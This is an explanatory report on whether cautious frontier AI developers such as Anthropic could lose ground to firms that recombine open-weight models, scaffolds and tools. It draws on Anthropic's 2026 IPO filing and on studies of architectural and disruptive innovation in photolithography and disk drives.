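# Can Cautious AI Developers Be Displaced by Companies That Recombine Existing Components?

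## What does it mean for a cautious AI developer to be displaced?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Some frontier developers are cautious, meaning that they accept delays, costs or lost sales to reduce the risk of great harm from the technology, for example by holding models back, testing extensively or turning away customers. Observers disagree about which companies qualify as cautious. The worry is that these companies could lose their place to newcomers that build products from existing models, tools and software instead of training frontier models themselves.

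Business scholars have described similar displacement in older industries in two ways. In architectural innovation, a firm changes how a product's parts connect but keeps the core design of each part. In disruptive innovation, an entrant (a firm new to the market) starts with a worse product, improves it and takes the incumbents' customers. Whether either pattern fits AI depends on what AI companies sell and what goes into their products.

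### What a frontier developer sells

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes that revenue to metered use of the models and to subscriptions. With metered use, another company's software sends requests to Claude over the internet, and the company pays for what it uses. An airline, for example, could use Claude to answer questions in the chat window on its website, and its passengers might never learn which model was answering them. Anthropic also sells finished products, and according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), customers are moving beyond plain model access to products such as Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and Cowork, which Anthropic aims at other office work.

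Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year at the time of the filing, up from 950 in September 2025. But many of these customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and compete with it.

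### The layers of an AI product

The bottom layer is computing power, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train models and run them for customers. It is Anthropic's largest expense. Tully counts seven supply contracts worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic must pay about 70 per cent of that sum even if it doesn't use the machines.

The trained model comes next. It is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on enormous quantities of text and other data. On its own, a model takes text in and gives text out, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It keeps no memory between requests and stops after each answer. Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, but an open-weight model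 is one whose weights other people can download, run and modify under a licence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper, warns that nobody can contain such a model after its release and that others can alter it to get round its safeguards. Misuse is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

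Further training adapts an existing model to a new use. A company might train the model on computer code, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) repeats a finding from the same International AI Safety Report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Distillation is a kind of further training in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another. It lets a company improve a weak model using a strong one that it could not have built.

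The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. Hugging Face distinguishes the scaffolding (the instructions and tool descriptions) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop), but most writers use the words interchangeably. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also include rules for what the model sees at each step, documents that explain how to do a particular job, calls to other models, and procedures that run a task several times and pick the best answer. The tools themselves are another layer, and can be search engines, databases, calendars or any other program that the scaffold lets the model operate. The last layer is customers and everything that connects a company to them, such as sales channels, contracts and trust.

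These layers are quite easy to separate. Claude Code works closely with Anthropic's own models, but Hugging Face names other scaffolds, such as Hermes Agent, that accept any model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands.

Suppose a small software firm wants to sell dentists an assistant that answers patients' messages and books their appointments. The firm downloads an open-weight model and rents a few machines to run it. It removes the patients' names from several thousand old messages and trains the model further on them, so that its replies sound like those of a dental surgery. Then it writes a scaffold, which contains standing instructions (keep it short, never diagnose), a record of each patient's earlier messages, and a loop. In the loop, the scaffold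 passes a patient's message to the model, the model outputs a request for Thursday's free slots, and the scaffold fetches them from the calendar and returns them to the model. This continues until the model produces a confirmation. If a message mentions severe pain, the scaffold stops the loop and alerts the receptionist. The calendar and the text-messaging service are the tools.

If the replies were still clumsy, the firm could ask a frontier model a few thousand sample questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the frontier developer's terms might well forbid it. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. The software firm contributes only the arrangement of parts that others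 invented and some knowledge of how a dental surgery works.

### What caution consists of

Caution takes several forms, the most familiar of which is testing before release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the dangers of its models, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers and pay people to look for ways around its safeguards. Such testing finds real faults. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

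Delay is a greater sacrifice, and Anthropic commits to it only under certain conditions. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress) until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes a similar commitment if all competitors at that level already have strong protections. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

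A developer can also release a model but restrict who may use it, or for what. Anthropic filters out requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but exempts trusted users from these filters. It also has a limited-access programme, Project Glasswing, which The State of AI mentions alongside a cybersecurity model called Claude Mythos Preview.

Finally, a developer can refuse to allow some uses altogether. Anthropic would not give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic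 in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Whether cautious developers stay in front could affect people outside these companies. Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that they were not confident it would go well. On that view, it is better for careful people to build the most powerful systems than to leave the work to others. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

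Anthropic has already changed what it promises because of this argument. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy as rewritten in February 2026, the company's main justification for the rewrite was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an older essay whose writer already feared that responsible companies would keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

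The case for keeping cautious firms in front assumes that they behave differently once they are there, and a company that relaxes its promises to stay in front weakens that assumption. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares, states that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more skeptical, arguing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

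### Three kinds of loss

"Displacement" can mean losing revenue, the technical lead, or influence over rules and norms, and a company can lose one without losing the others.

Revenue is the easiest measure of displacement to observe. Delaying a release directly threatens revenue because customers move to new models quickly. Lorica notes that models Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. A competitor can also reduce an incumbent's revenue without taking any customers, if a cheap alternative forces the incumbent to lower its price. A falling market share does not always mean falling sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second, but Mowshowitz still judges that the company struggled relative to OpenAI.

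The developer with the most capable model holds the technical lead, whether or not that model is on sale. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use gives up revenue but may hold its lead, while one that falls behind may keep selling to satisfied customers for a long time. For Anthropic, losing the lead would also directly affect safety, because its commitment to delay a highly capable model lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

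The safety argument rests mostly on influence, which is harder to measure. Anthropic hopes to spread its standards through example, industry groups and policy advocacy, all of which work better for a company that others have to take seriously. But a company can also lose influence for reasons that have little to do with sales or capability. When federal agencies stopped using Claude, Anthropic lost standing with the government whose rules it hoped to shape, even though no competitor had overtaken it.

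### Newcomers and other large laboratories

Much of what looks like displacement is ordinary rivalry between frontier developers. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on the practical quality of its models relative to others: users disliked several releases, the Fable model had data-retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some observers attribute part of the weakness to the season. OpenAI trains its own models and, like Anthropic, pays for vast amounts of computing power, so this is not a case of a newcomer recombining existing components.

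The difference affects which remedies could work. To prevent a race among developers, Anthropic would prefer that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers at once, so that none gains by cutting corners. It also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Such a rule could restrain a hasty rival laboratory, but it probably wouldn't cover the dentists' software firm, and the model on that firm's machines would keep working whatever the frontier developers agreed. To affect such a firm, a rule would have to apply to the maker of the open-weight model before the model is released.

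### The argument in five links

The worry about recombining entrants is a chain of five claims, any of which can fail on its own.

1. **The parts are available.** Entrants can obtain a capable model, a scaffold, tools and enough computing power to run them. The claim fails if the makers of strong open-weight models stop releasing them.
2. **Recombined, the parts come close to the best products.** A good scaffold and some further training would have to make up for a weaker model. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this favours small firms, since the same techniques may help expensive models more.
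3. **Customers switch.** Buyers may prefer a supplier they trust, or entrants may find new buyers and leave the incumbent's alone.
4. **The incumbent cannot or will not respond.** A frontier developer could copy the new arrangement, cut its prices or build a better scaffold for its own model.
5. **Caution is part of the reason.** Testing, delay, restricted access or refused uses must have opened a gap that the entrant filled, or kept the incumbent from closing it.

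The following sections test these claims. The argument can be weaker than it seems because it needs all of them to be true. If each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 17 per cent. Some of the claims could also be true without the others. For example, entrants might take a great deal of business from frontier developers only by charging less, in which case a cautious company would lose those customers even if it dropped all its safety tests.

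## Why did rearranging familiar parts defeat established firms?

Some well-known firms tried for years to copy a new arrangement of familiar parts and could not, even though established firms usually understand the parts of their products better than any newcomer does. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offered the classic explanation and illustrated it with the history of a machine that prints circuits on computer chips.

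Management scholars at the time mostly divided innovations into incremental and radical ones. Incremental innovations refine an existing design and tend to favour established firms because they draw on skills those firms already have. Radical innovations rest on different scientific or engineering principles and often give newcomers an opening. Henderson and Clark pointed to cases that fitted neither description.

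Xerox, the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, faced competitors in the mid-1970s whose machines were much smaller and more reliable. The new copiers needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technology. Even so, Xerox took almost eight years of false starts to release a competitive model, and in that time it lost half its market share.

RCA, an American electronics company, had a similar experience with portable radios. Its engineers built a prototype transistor radio in the mid-1950s, and the company already knew a great deal about transistors, radio circuits, speakers and tuning devices. But it saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony, then a small and fairly new firm, used the small transistor radio to enter the American market and stayed ahead of RCA with better sound and FM reception. For many years Sony built its radios with technology licensed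 from RCA.

### Parts and the links between them

To explain such cases, Henderson and Clark distinguished a firm's knowledge of each part from its knowledge of how the parts fit together. They defined a component as a physically distinct piece of the product that does a definite job and embodies a basic design idea. A fan's electric motor, for instance, embodies one idea about how to turn the blade. Component knowledge covers these ideas and how to make working parts from them. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts work together, such as how a fan's motor, blade, guard, controls and housing affect one another.

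An innovation can upset either kind of knowledge, both or neither.

| | Same basic ideas behind the parts | New basic ideas behind the parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same links between the parts** | Incremental: a ceiling fan with a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a telephone with digital instead of analogue dialling |
| **New links between the parts** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

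A company that makes large ceiling fans can improve the blades without learning anything new about how the parts combine. A switch to central air conditioning would make most of its knowledge useless, because compressors and refrigerants belong to other technical disciplines. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but they sit close together in a small case inside the room, so motor size, blade size, housing weight and airflow affect one another in new ways. The company understands every part but doesn't know how to combine them into a good portable fan.

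The table's four categories blend into one another, and Henderson and Clark did not intend them as strict divisions. An architectural innovation often begins with a change to one part, perhaps only to its size, that changes how that part interacts with the rest.

How hard it is to rearrange parts depends on how they connect. Langlois (2017), in *Fission, Forking, and Fine Tuning*, compares the purest form of architectural innovation to Lego bricks, which people can join in endless ways without altering a brick. Standard connections make rearrangement easy, presumably as easy for an established firm as for a newcomer. Rearrangement gets harder when a change in one part forces changes in many others, as it did in the products of the firms that Henderson and Clark studied.

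### How firms stop noticing the arrangement

Early car makers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, steering wheels and tillers, and wooden and metal bodies. The industry eventually settled on a dominant design, a set of basic choices that nearly all makers accept and that engineers no longer reopen with each new model. For cars, it included a petrol engine that drove the wheels through a transmission. After that, a company gained little by studying steam cars. Firms competed by improving the parts and focused their research there.

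Knowledge of the arrangement then becomes part of a firm's habits. Henderson and Clark give the example of a fan company whose motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week. The meeting is a communication channel that exists because somebody once learned that motors and blades affect each other. People also learn what to ignore. Control designers may learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they filter out the rest. And if engineers have found that the best way to make a fan quieter is to look at how the motor sits in its housing, they will look there first the next time. These habits save a great deal of time, and people can follow them without remembering the reasons for them.

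A radical innovation is easy to notice because the parts themselves are different, but an architectural innovation is easy to miss because it rearranges familiar parts. The motor group and the blade group keep meeting every week, possibly to discuss the wrong things, and the first warning may be a product that doesn't work. Established aircraft makers understood that they would have to learn about jet engines, but they did not see how the new engine would change its relations with the rest of the plane, and this helped Boeing take the lead. In the 1970s, a car maker used its normal methods to design an engine cover in a new lightweight steel. Those methods had always worked with the old steel, though no one fully understood why, and in tests the new cover shook with the engine's vibrations.

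Even a firm that recognises the change has to learn the new arrangement. It will be tempted to patch its existing habits, since it can't easily tell which are out of date. A newcomer has to learn the same things, but can organise itself around the new design from the start. The theory therefore predicts that established firms may spend heavily on the new product and still make a poor one, which complacent management alone would not explain.

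### The machines that print chips

Henderson and Clark looked for this pattern among the makers of photolithographic aligners. Chips are made on a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. The aligner positions a kind of stencil, called a mask, over the wafer and shines light through it, which changes the coating in the mask's pattern. The chipmaker then strips away the exposed coating and adds or etches material in the gaps. It may repeat this process up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one below.

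In two years of fieldwork, they collected the research costs and sales revenue of every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, until 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and asked the interviewees to check the written histories.

The basic technology hardly changed in that time. An aligner still needed a light source, a way of carrying the image of the mask to the wafer, an alignment system and a mechanism to hold everything in place. But the way these parts worked together changed four times.

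| Generation | How the machine worked | Leader's share of sales | Other leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touched the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | Kasper, 17% |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separated mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors projected the image and scanned it across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projected the image, and the machine repeated it step by step across the wafer | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
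| Second-generation stepper | The machine had larger lenses and aligned itself afresh at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The percentages are shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation. Nikon's figure is provisional because chipmakers had only just begun to buy second-generation steppers by then. No firm led two generations in a row, although in nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new kind of machine.

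According to *The Other Disruption* (2017), aligner prices stayed stable through all four changes, so the newcomers did not win by charging less. In Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, by contrast, newcomers push prices down.

Kasper Instruments is the best documented of the defeated firms. It opened in 1968 and by 1973 was supplying about half of the market for contact aligners. Those machines were simple and quick, but pressing the mask against the wafer could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Kasper introduced an early solution in 1973, a contact aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. Nearly half of the machines it sold from 1974 onwards had this feature, but customers rarely used it.

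The reason was the small mechanism that set the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, the two touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel, so the mechanism only has to separate them during alignment. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, while the light is on. How well it does so depends as much on its connections with the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its range and made only slight changes to the old mechanism, which was not accurate or steady enough.

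When customers complained about its proximity aligner, Kasper blamed errors in the way they processed their wafers, because such errors had caused most of the problems with its contact aligners. It spent very little time on the gap mechanism. Canon then released its own proximity aligner. A team at Kasper judged it by the standards they used for contact aligners and pronounced it "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. Canon had redesigned the gap mechanism, but the team did not consider that important. Kasper's sales declined steadily, and it left the industry in 1981.

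Later leaders made related mistakes. When Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared the scanner with the stepper, they forecast the progress of individual parts quite accurately but did not foresee how better lenses and better coatings would together favour the stepper. GCA called Nikon's stepper a copy, just as Kasper had done with Canon's aligner. GCA eventually recognised the threat but still could not match the machine. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the aligner, and GCA had organised its engineers by component, with few people whose job was to understand such connections.

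None of these companies fell behind because it held a product back. The aligner study is evidence about whether an incumbent can respond to a newcomer's arrangement of familiar parts, but not about whether caution would have made matters worse.

### Unwilling or unable

Economists had a different explanation for why established firms lose to newcomers. An established firm has less reason to invest in a product that makes the old one obsolete, because the new product would partly replace its own sales (an effect known as cannibalization), while a newcomer would gain a whole market. On this account the established firm could build the new product but doesn't try hard enough, while on Henderson and Clark's account it tries and does the job badly. Both accounts predict that newcomers will win when the change is large, so we can't tell which is right by counting the winners.

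Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used the aligner data to try to separate weak incentives from incompetence as explanations. An innovation can be radical in an economic sense, if it makes existing products uncompetitive, or in an organisational sense, if it makes a firm's existing knowledge less useful. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, every innovation in her data was incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organisational sense. Older aligners remained on sale alongside the newer ones. Established firms therefore had good reason to invest, and if they still did badly, weak incentives could not be the whole explanation.

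Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the economists would expect. They also spent heavily on the machines that upset their existing knowledge, but there their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. *The Other Disruption* puts the newcomers' average share at more than half of the market in their first year, while an established firm that was first with a new arrangement gained only 7 per cent. This supports Henderson and Clark's explanation over the economists', at least for aligners. It also implies that established firms won't get far by spending more on research in the same way, as they could if the problem were too little investment.

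### Forecasts of the end of optical lithography

While the leaders were losing to new arrangements of familiar parts, industry experts expected a much more dramatic change. From 1977 on, they predicted that light would soon be too coarse for printing chips and that machines using X-rays or electron beams would take over. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines why the predictions kept failing.

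The forecasters had started from standard optics. The smallest detail that an aligner can print, its resolution, is given by

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on things like the quality of the lens and the chemistry of the coating. A larger lens prints finer detail, but it also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp:

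depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. If k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 0.5, the two formulas cap the numerical aperture at 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 0.24 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a resolution limit of about 1.44 micrometres.

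The forecasters' formulas were sound, but most of the numbers in them reflected current practice, which the forecasters mistook for physical limits. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus roughly equal to the resolution, which allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5 and so a limit of 0.48 micrometres. Nikon and Canon made lenses that Western experts had not thought possible. Better coatings and finer control in the factory brought k₁ down to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory. The figure of 0.167 had also come partly from the scanner, whose mirrors were very difficult to build with a larger aperture. Steppers used lenses that light passes through, which could have much larger apertures.

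By 1994 the estimated limit had fallen to about 0.2 micrometres, and optical machines still dominated the industry, although everyone had expected new physics to replace them. New arrangements of the old technology had displaced one market leader after another.

### ASML and the assembled machine

Nikon and Canon together held 70 to 75 per cent of the world market until about 1995, according to Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*. Then ASML, a Dutch company that had grown out of the electronics group Philips in 1984, overtook them. Its share was under 10 per cent in 1990, 14 per cent in 1995, about 30 per cent in 2000 and more than 50 per cent by 2002.

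ASML looks like a model for companies hoping to win by combining other firms' parts. It designed its lithography machines and assembled them in plants that added less than a tenth of each machine's value. Zeiss supplied the lenses and Philips the moving stages that carry the mask and the wafer, whereas Nikon and Canon made most of these components themselves. Many observers attribute ASML's success to modular design, which let chipmakers remove a stage for maintenance or exchange a lens in their own factories.

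Chuma doubts that this is enough to explain it. In a truly modular product, good parts guarantee a good whole, but an aligner has to be more precise than any of its parts, so somebody must tune each finished machine. Final assembly, customisation and testing took ASML about 44 to 70 days. That was faster than Nikon's roughly 76 to 120 days, but still far more work than simply connecting modules. A newcomer also couldn't have bought the same parts, because ASML had exclusive arrangements with Zeiss and Philips. Chuma argues that the three behaved almost like a single company.

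He thinks the modular structure mattered most during development, when it helped people from different organisations understand one another. As circuits shrank in the 1990s, a printing fault could come from the aligner, the coating, the mask or the chipmaker's own process, and no single firm had all the expertise to trace it. ASML installed its prototypes at IMEC, a Belgian research institute. In a project that began there in 1999, seven ASML researchers worked with 17 from coating manufacturers and 13 from chipmakers, including Intel. Nikon and Canon had nothing quite like it. Nikon, at least, was not short of good components. In 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay it $147 million in licence fees to settle a dispute over its patents.

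Another possible explanation is the decline of Nikon and Canon's customers, the Japanese chipmakers. Chuma tested this with market shares from 1986 to 2003. Japan's falling share of world chip sales did hurt Nikon, and probably Canon. But after allowing for this, Chuma still found that Nikon lost ground and ASML gained once machines using shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light took over in the late 1990s. The data cover only 18 years, so the result is suggestive at best.

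### How far the evidence reaches

Henderson and Clark acknowledged that architecture was not the only cause of the failures they described. Kasper struggled with automatic alignment and with high-volume manufacturing, and it changed its top managers several times. There is a rival explanation for GCA as well. Chuma notes that GCA depended on outside suppliers for its lenses and counts this among the reasons it left the market, so Nikon may have won partly through a better component. (ASML bought its lenses from Zeiss too, and it prospered.)

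Leadership in the industry could also change without a new arrangement of parts. Kulicke and Soffa, which introduced the first successful aligner in 1965, held nearly all of a tiny market for nine years before Cobilt and Kasper replaced it. Henderson and Clark do not count that episode among their four architectural changes. If leaders in a young, fast-moving industry often lose their position anyway, the four later losses are weaker evidence for the effect of rearranging parts than they seem.

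The winners, Nikon and Canon, were large companies with long experience in optics. Nikon's first stepper came out of a research project that the Japanese government and industry had begun jointly in 1976. Canon's later history suggests that a beaten firm can recover. It had only 9 per cent of sales of first-generation steppers, but afterwards shared the lead with Nikon for years.

A more basic weakness is the choice of cases. Henderson and Clark picked the aligner industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms, and Xerox and RCA were included because they struggled. Nobody counted the new arrangements that established firms adopted without trouble. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, by contrast, starts from incumbents that survived radical and architectural change. Hindsight may also have influenced the classification,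 since Henderson and Clark decided which innovations were architectural after they knew who had won, and they relied heavily on interviews from 1987 and 1988. The products were also physical and took years to redesign. A software company might change its product in weeks, although its staff's habits may not change any faster.

Later statistical studies give the theory mixed support. Christensen, Suárez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, studied companies that entered the computer disk-drive industry. Entrants that offered a new arrangement of parts to a new group of customers were more likely to survive than those that relied on new components or went after existing customers. That fits Henderson and Clark's account, but the successful entrants differed in both design and market, so it is hard to tell how much the design contributed. The study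 also measured how newcomers fared, not whether incumbents lost their position.

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) traced the origins of 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products instead of hand-picking failures. Established firms introduced many of them, and after the Second World War they did so more often than outsiders. This casts doubt on the general idea that established firms can't cope with major change, but it doesn't directly test the claim about architectural innovation, because the innovations studied were radical.

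*What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012) is probably the study closest to the architectural claim. It follows makers of computer memory chips through 12 product generations between 1974 and 2005. Firms that made their own key components brought new generations to market sooner than firms that bought them, and this advantage was larger when a new generation depended on a new architecture than when it depended on a new component. That is the reverse of what the aligner story would predict if it meant that owning the parts is a handicap. Both findings can be true, because a firm that makes its own parts can adjust both sides of a connection at once if it notices that the connection has changed.

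## Do statistical tests bear out the theory of disruptive innovation?

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen gave another explanation for the fall of leading companies. Henderson and Clark argued that established firms try to make the new product and do it badly, whereas Christensen argued that they could make it well but decide not to because their best customers don't want it.

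Christensen developed the idea from the history of hard disk drives. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25 and then 3.5 inches. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, describe the pattern he saw. When an innovation gave customers more of what they already valued, such as storage capacity, established firms usually led the way and kept their position. Newcomers led when it offered something different, such as a small, light and rugged drive, and the established firms languished or failed.

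### Why a well-run firm might ignore a threat

The theory begins with the claim that products often improve faster than customers can use the improvements. Early personal computers were so slow that typists had to wait for them to catch up, but later ones were faster than most people needed. Christensen called this overshoot. It leaves room at the bottom of the market for a product that does less but is cheaper, smaller or easier to use.

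Most innovations are what Christensen called sustaining, meaning they improve a product in ways its main customers already care about. A disruptive innovation is worse by the usual measure and at first appeals only to customers on the fringe. Established firms have little reason to pursue it, since it offers lower margins and a smaller market, and their existing customers can't use it. A newcomer, which has no existing customers to please, sells to the fringe, improves the product until it is good enough for everyone else, and then takes the established firms' business.

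Christensen therefore blames managers for giving the money to other projects, whereas Henderson and Clark blamed gaps in the firm's knowledge. His theory also doesn't require any rearrangement of parts. Christensen and colleagues propose a different remedy too, saying that a leading firm can survive if it sets up a separate unit, free to adopt its own methods and pursue the new market. They cite a study of newspapers in which the one that kept its lead in the move from print to digital had separated its online business from the start.

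The theory has changed. Christensen first assumed that disruptive products start in the lowest tier of an existing market, as discount shops did. Later he added products that start with people who had bought nothing of the kind before, such as Sony's pocket radio. He and his co-authors also came to argue that the same technology can disrupt some companies and help others. The internet helped catalogue retailers do what they already did, but it threatened department stores, which could not use it to lower their costs.

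These changes made the theory more precise in some ways and harder to test in others. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, asked when a technology becomes disruptive, and for whom. Digital photography, for example, could be disruptive for film manufacturers, camera makers or photo-processing laboratories, possibly at different times. If observers can call a technology disruptive only after an established firm has fallen, the claim that disruptive technologies bring down established firms is true by definition. The definition is still unsettled. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on the theory, listed unresolved problems and proposed another definition.

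The theory of disruptive innovation has been popularized far more than it has been tested. Christensen and colleagues found that between 1993 and 2016 its terms appeared in 66,773 articles in newspapers, magazines and similar outlets, but in only 133 articles in academic management journals. They complain that many writers call any new threat disruptive, and that researchers often cite the founding works without engaging with the argument.

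### Disk-drive makers and new markets

The obvious place to test the theory is the hard disk drive industry, where it originated. King and Tucci, in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), collected data on all 174 companies that made hard disk drives between 1976 and 1995. Their main source was *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication that Christensen had also used.

King and Tucci tested two competing predictions. If Christensen was right, the more a firm had sold to its existing customers, the less likely it would be to enter the market for the next size of drive. But if selling drives teaches a firm things that are useful in the next market, and managers know this, firms with more experience would be more likely to enter. King and Tucci measured experience by the number of drives a firm had sold in earlier markets, giving less weight to older sales. They then estimated the chance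 that each firm would make the next size of drive in the following year, allowing for factors including its market share, its total sales and how advanced its drives were.

Having one standard deviation more experience than average raised a firm's estimated odds of entering by a factor of about 1.9. Firms with the most advanced drives were no less likely to enter than others, although the theory suggests they would be too busy serving demanding customers.

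King and Tucci also estimated how entering a new market affected a firm's sales. Firms that enter may be stronger to begin with, so King and Tucci used a statistical method that corrects for this and estimates what a firm would have sold if it had chosen differently. An average firm that entered the 5.25-inch market could expect to sell about 87,000 drives, compared with about 6,000 if it had stayed out. An average firm that stayed out could expect to sell about 3,000, compared with about 18,000 if it had entered.

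The last pair of figures could reflect the missed opportunities Christensen described, but the firms that stayed out were the less experienced ones, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts. King and Tucci also point out that entry costs money, and that if all these firms had entered, the extra competition might have made the market unprofitable for everyone. By 1995, eight of the ten largest makers had moved from an earlier size of drive, and five of those had started with 14-inch drives.

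Christensen's strongest evidence was that the few leading firms changed order from one drive size to the next. King and Tucci did not try to explain this, and they allow that experience might hold a firm back once it leads the market. They checked whether the top five firms were slower to enter new markets and found no significant difference, but five firms per transition is a small sample. So their study is good evidence that established disk-drive makers in general could respond, but weak evidence about the leaders.

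### Why incumbents were slower

Even if more experienced firms are more likely to enter than less experienced ones, established firms as a group could still be slower than newcomers. They were slower in disk drives, according to a 2013 draft in which the economist Mitsuru Igami set out to explain the delay. Only about half of the established firms ever adopted the next size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

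He considered three influences on how quickly an established firm adopts a new technology. Cannibalization, the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product, slows the firm down. Pre-emption speeds it up, because a firm that moves early can discourage rivals from entering. The cost of adoption could have either effect, since an established firm might be slow and bureaucratic or might have useful skills and equipment.

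These influences are hard to separate because they act at the same time, so Igami built a model of the industry. He focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes were used in desktop computers and competed directly. From prices and sales, he estimated how readily buyers would switch between sizes. He then calculated how much profit each kind of firm would make against any given number of competitors, and estimated the adoption costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drive, entered or quit.

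He then used the model to rerun the history with one influence removed at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each established firm into one business that made the old drives and another that could develop new ones without regard to the first's sales. These simulated new ventures adopted the new drive much sooner, and in the 1990s about as many of them as newcomers were making it. When he removed pre-emption instead, the gap between established firms and newcomers grew by 59 per cent.

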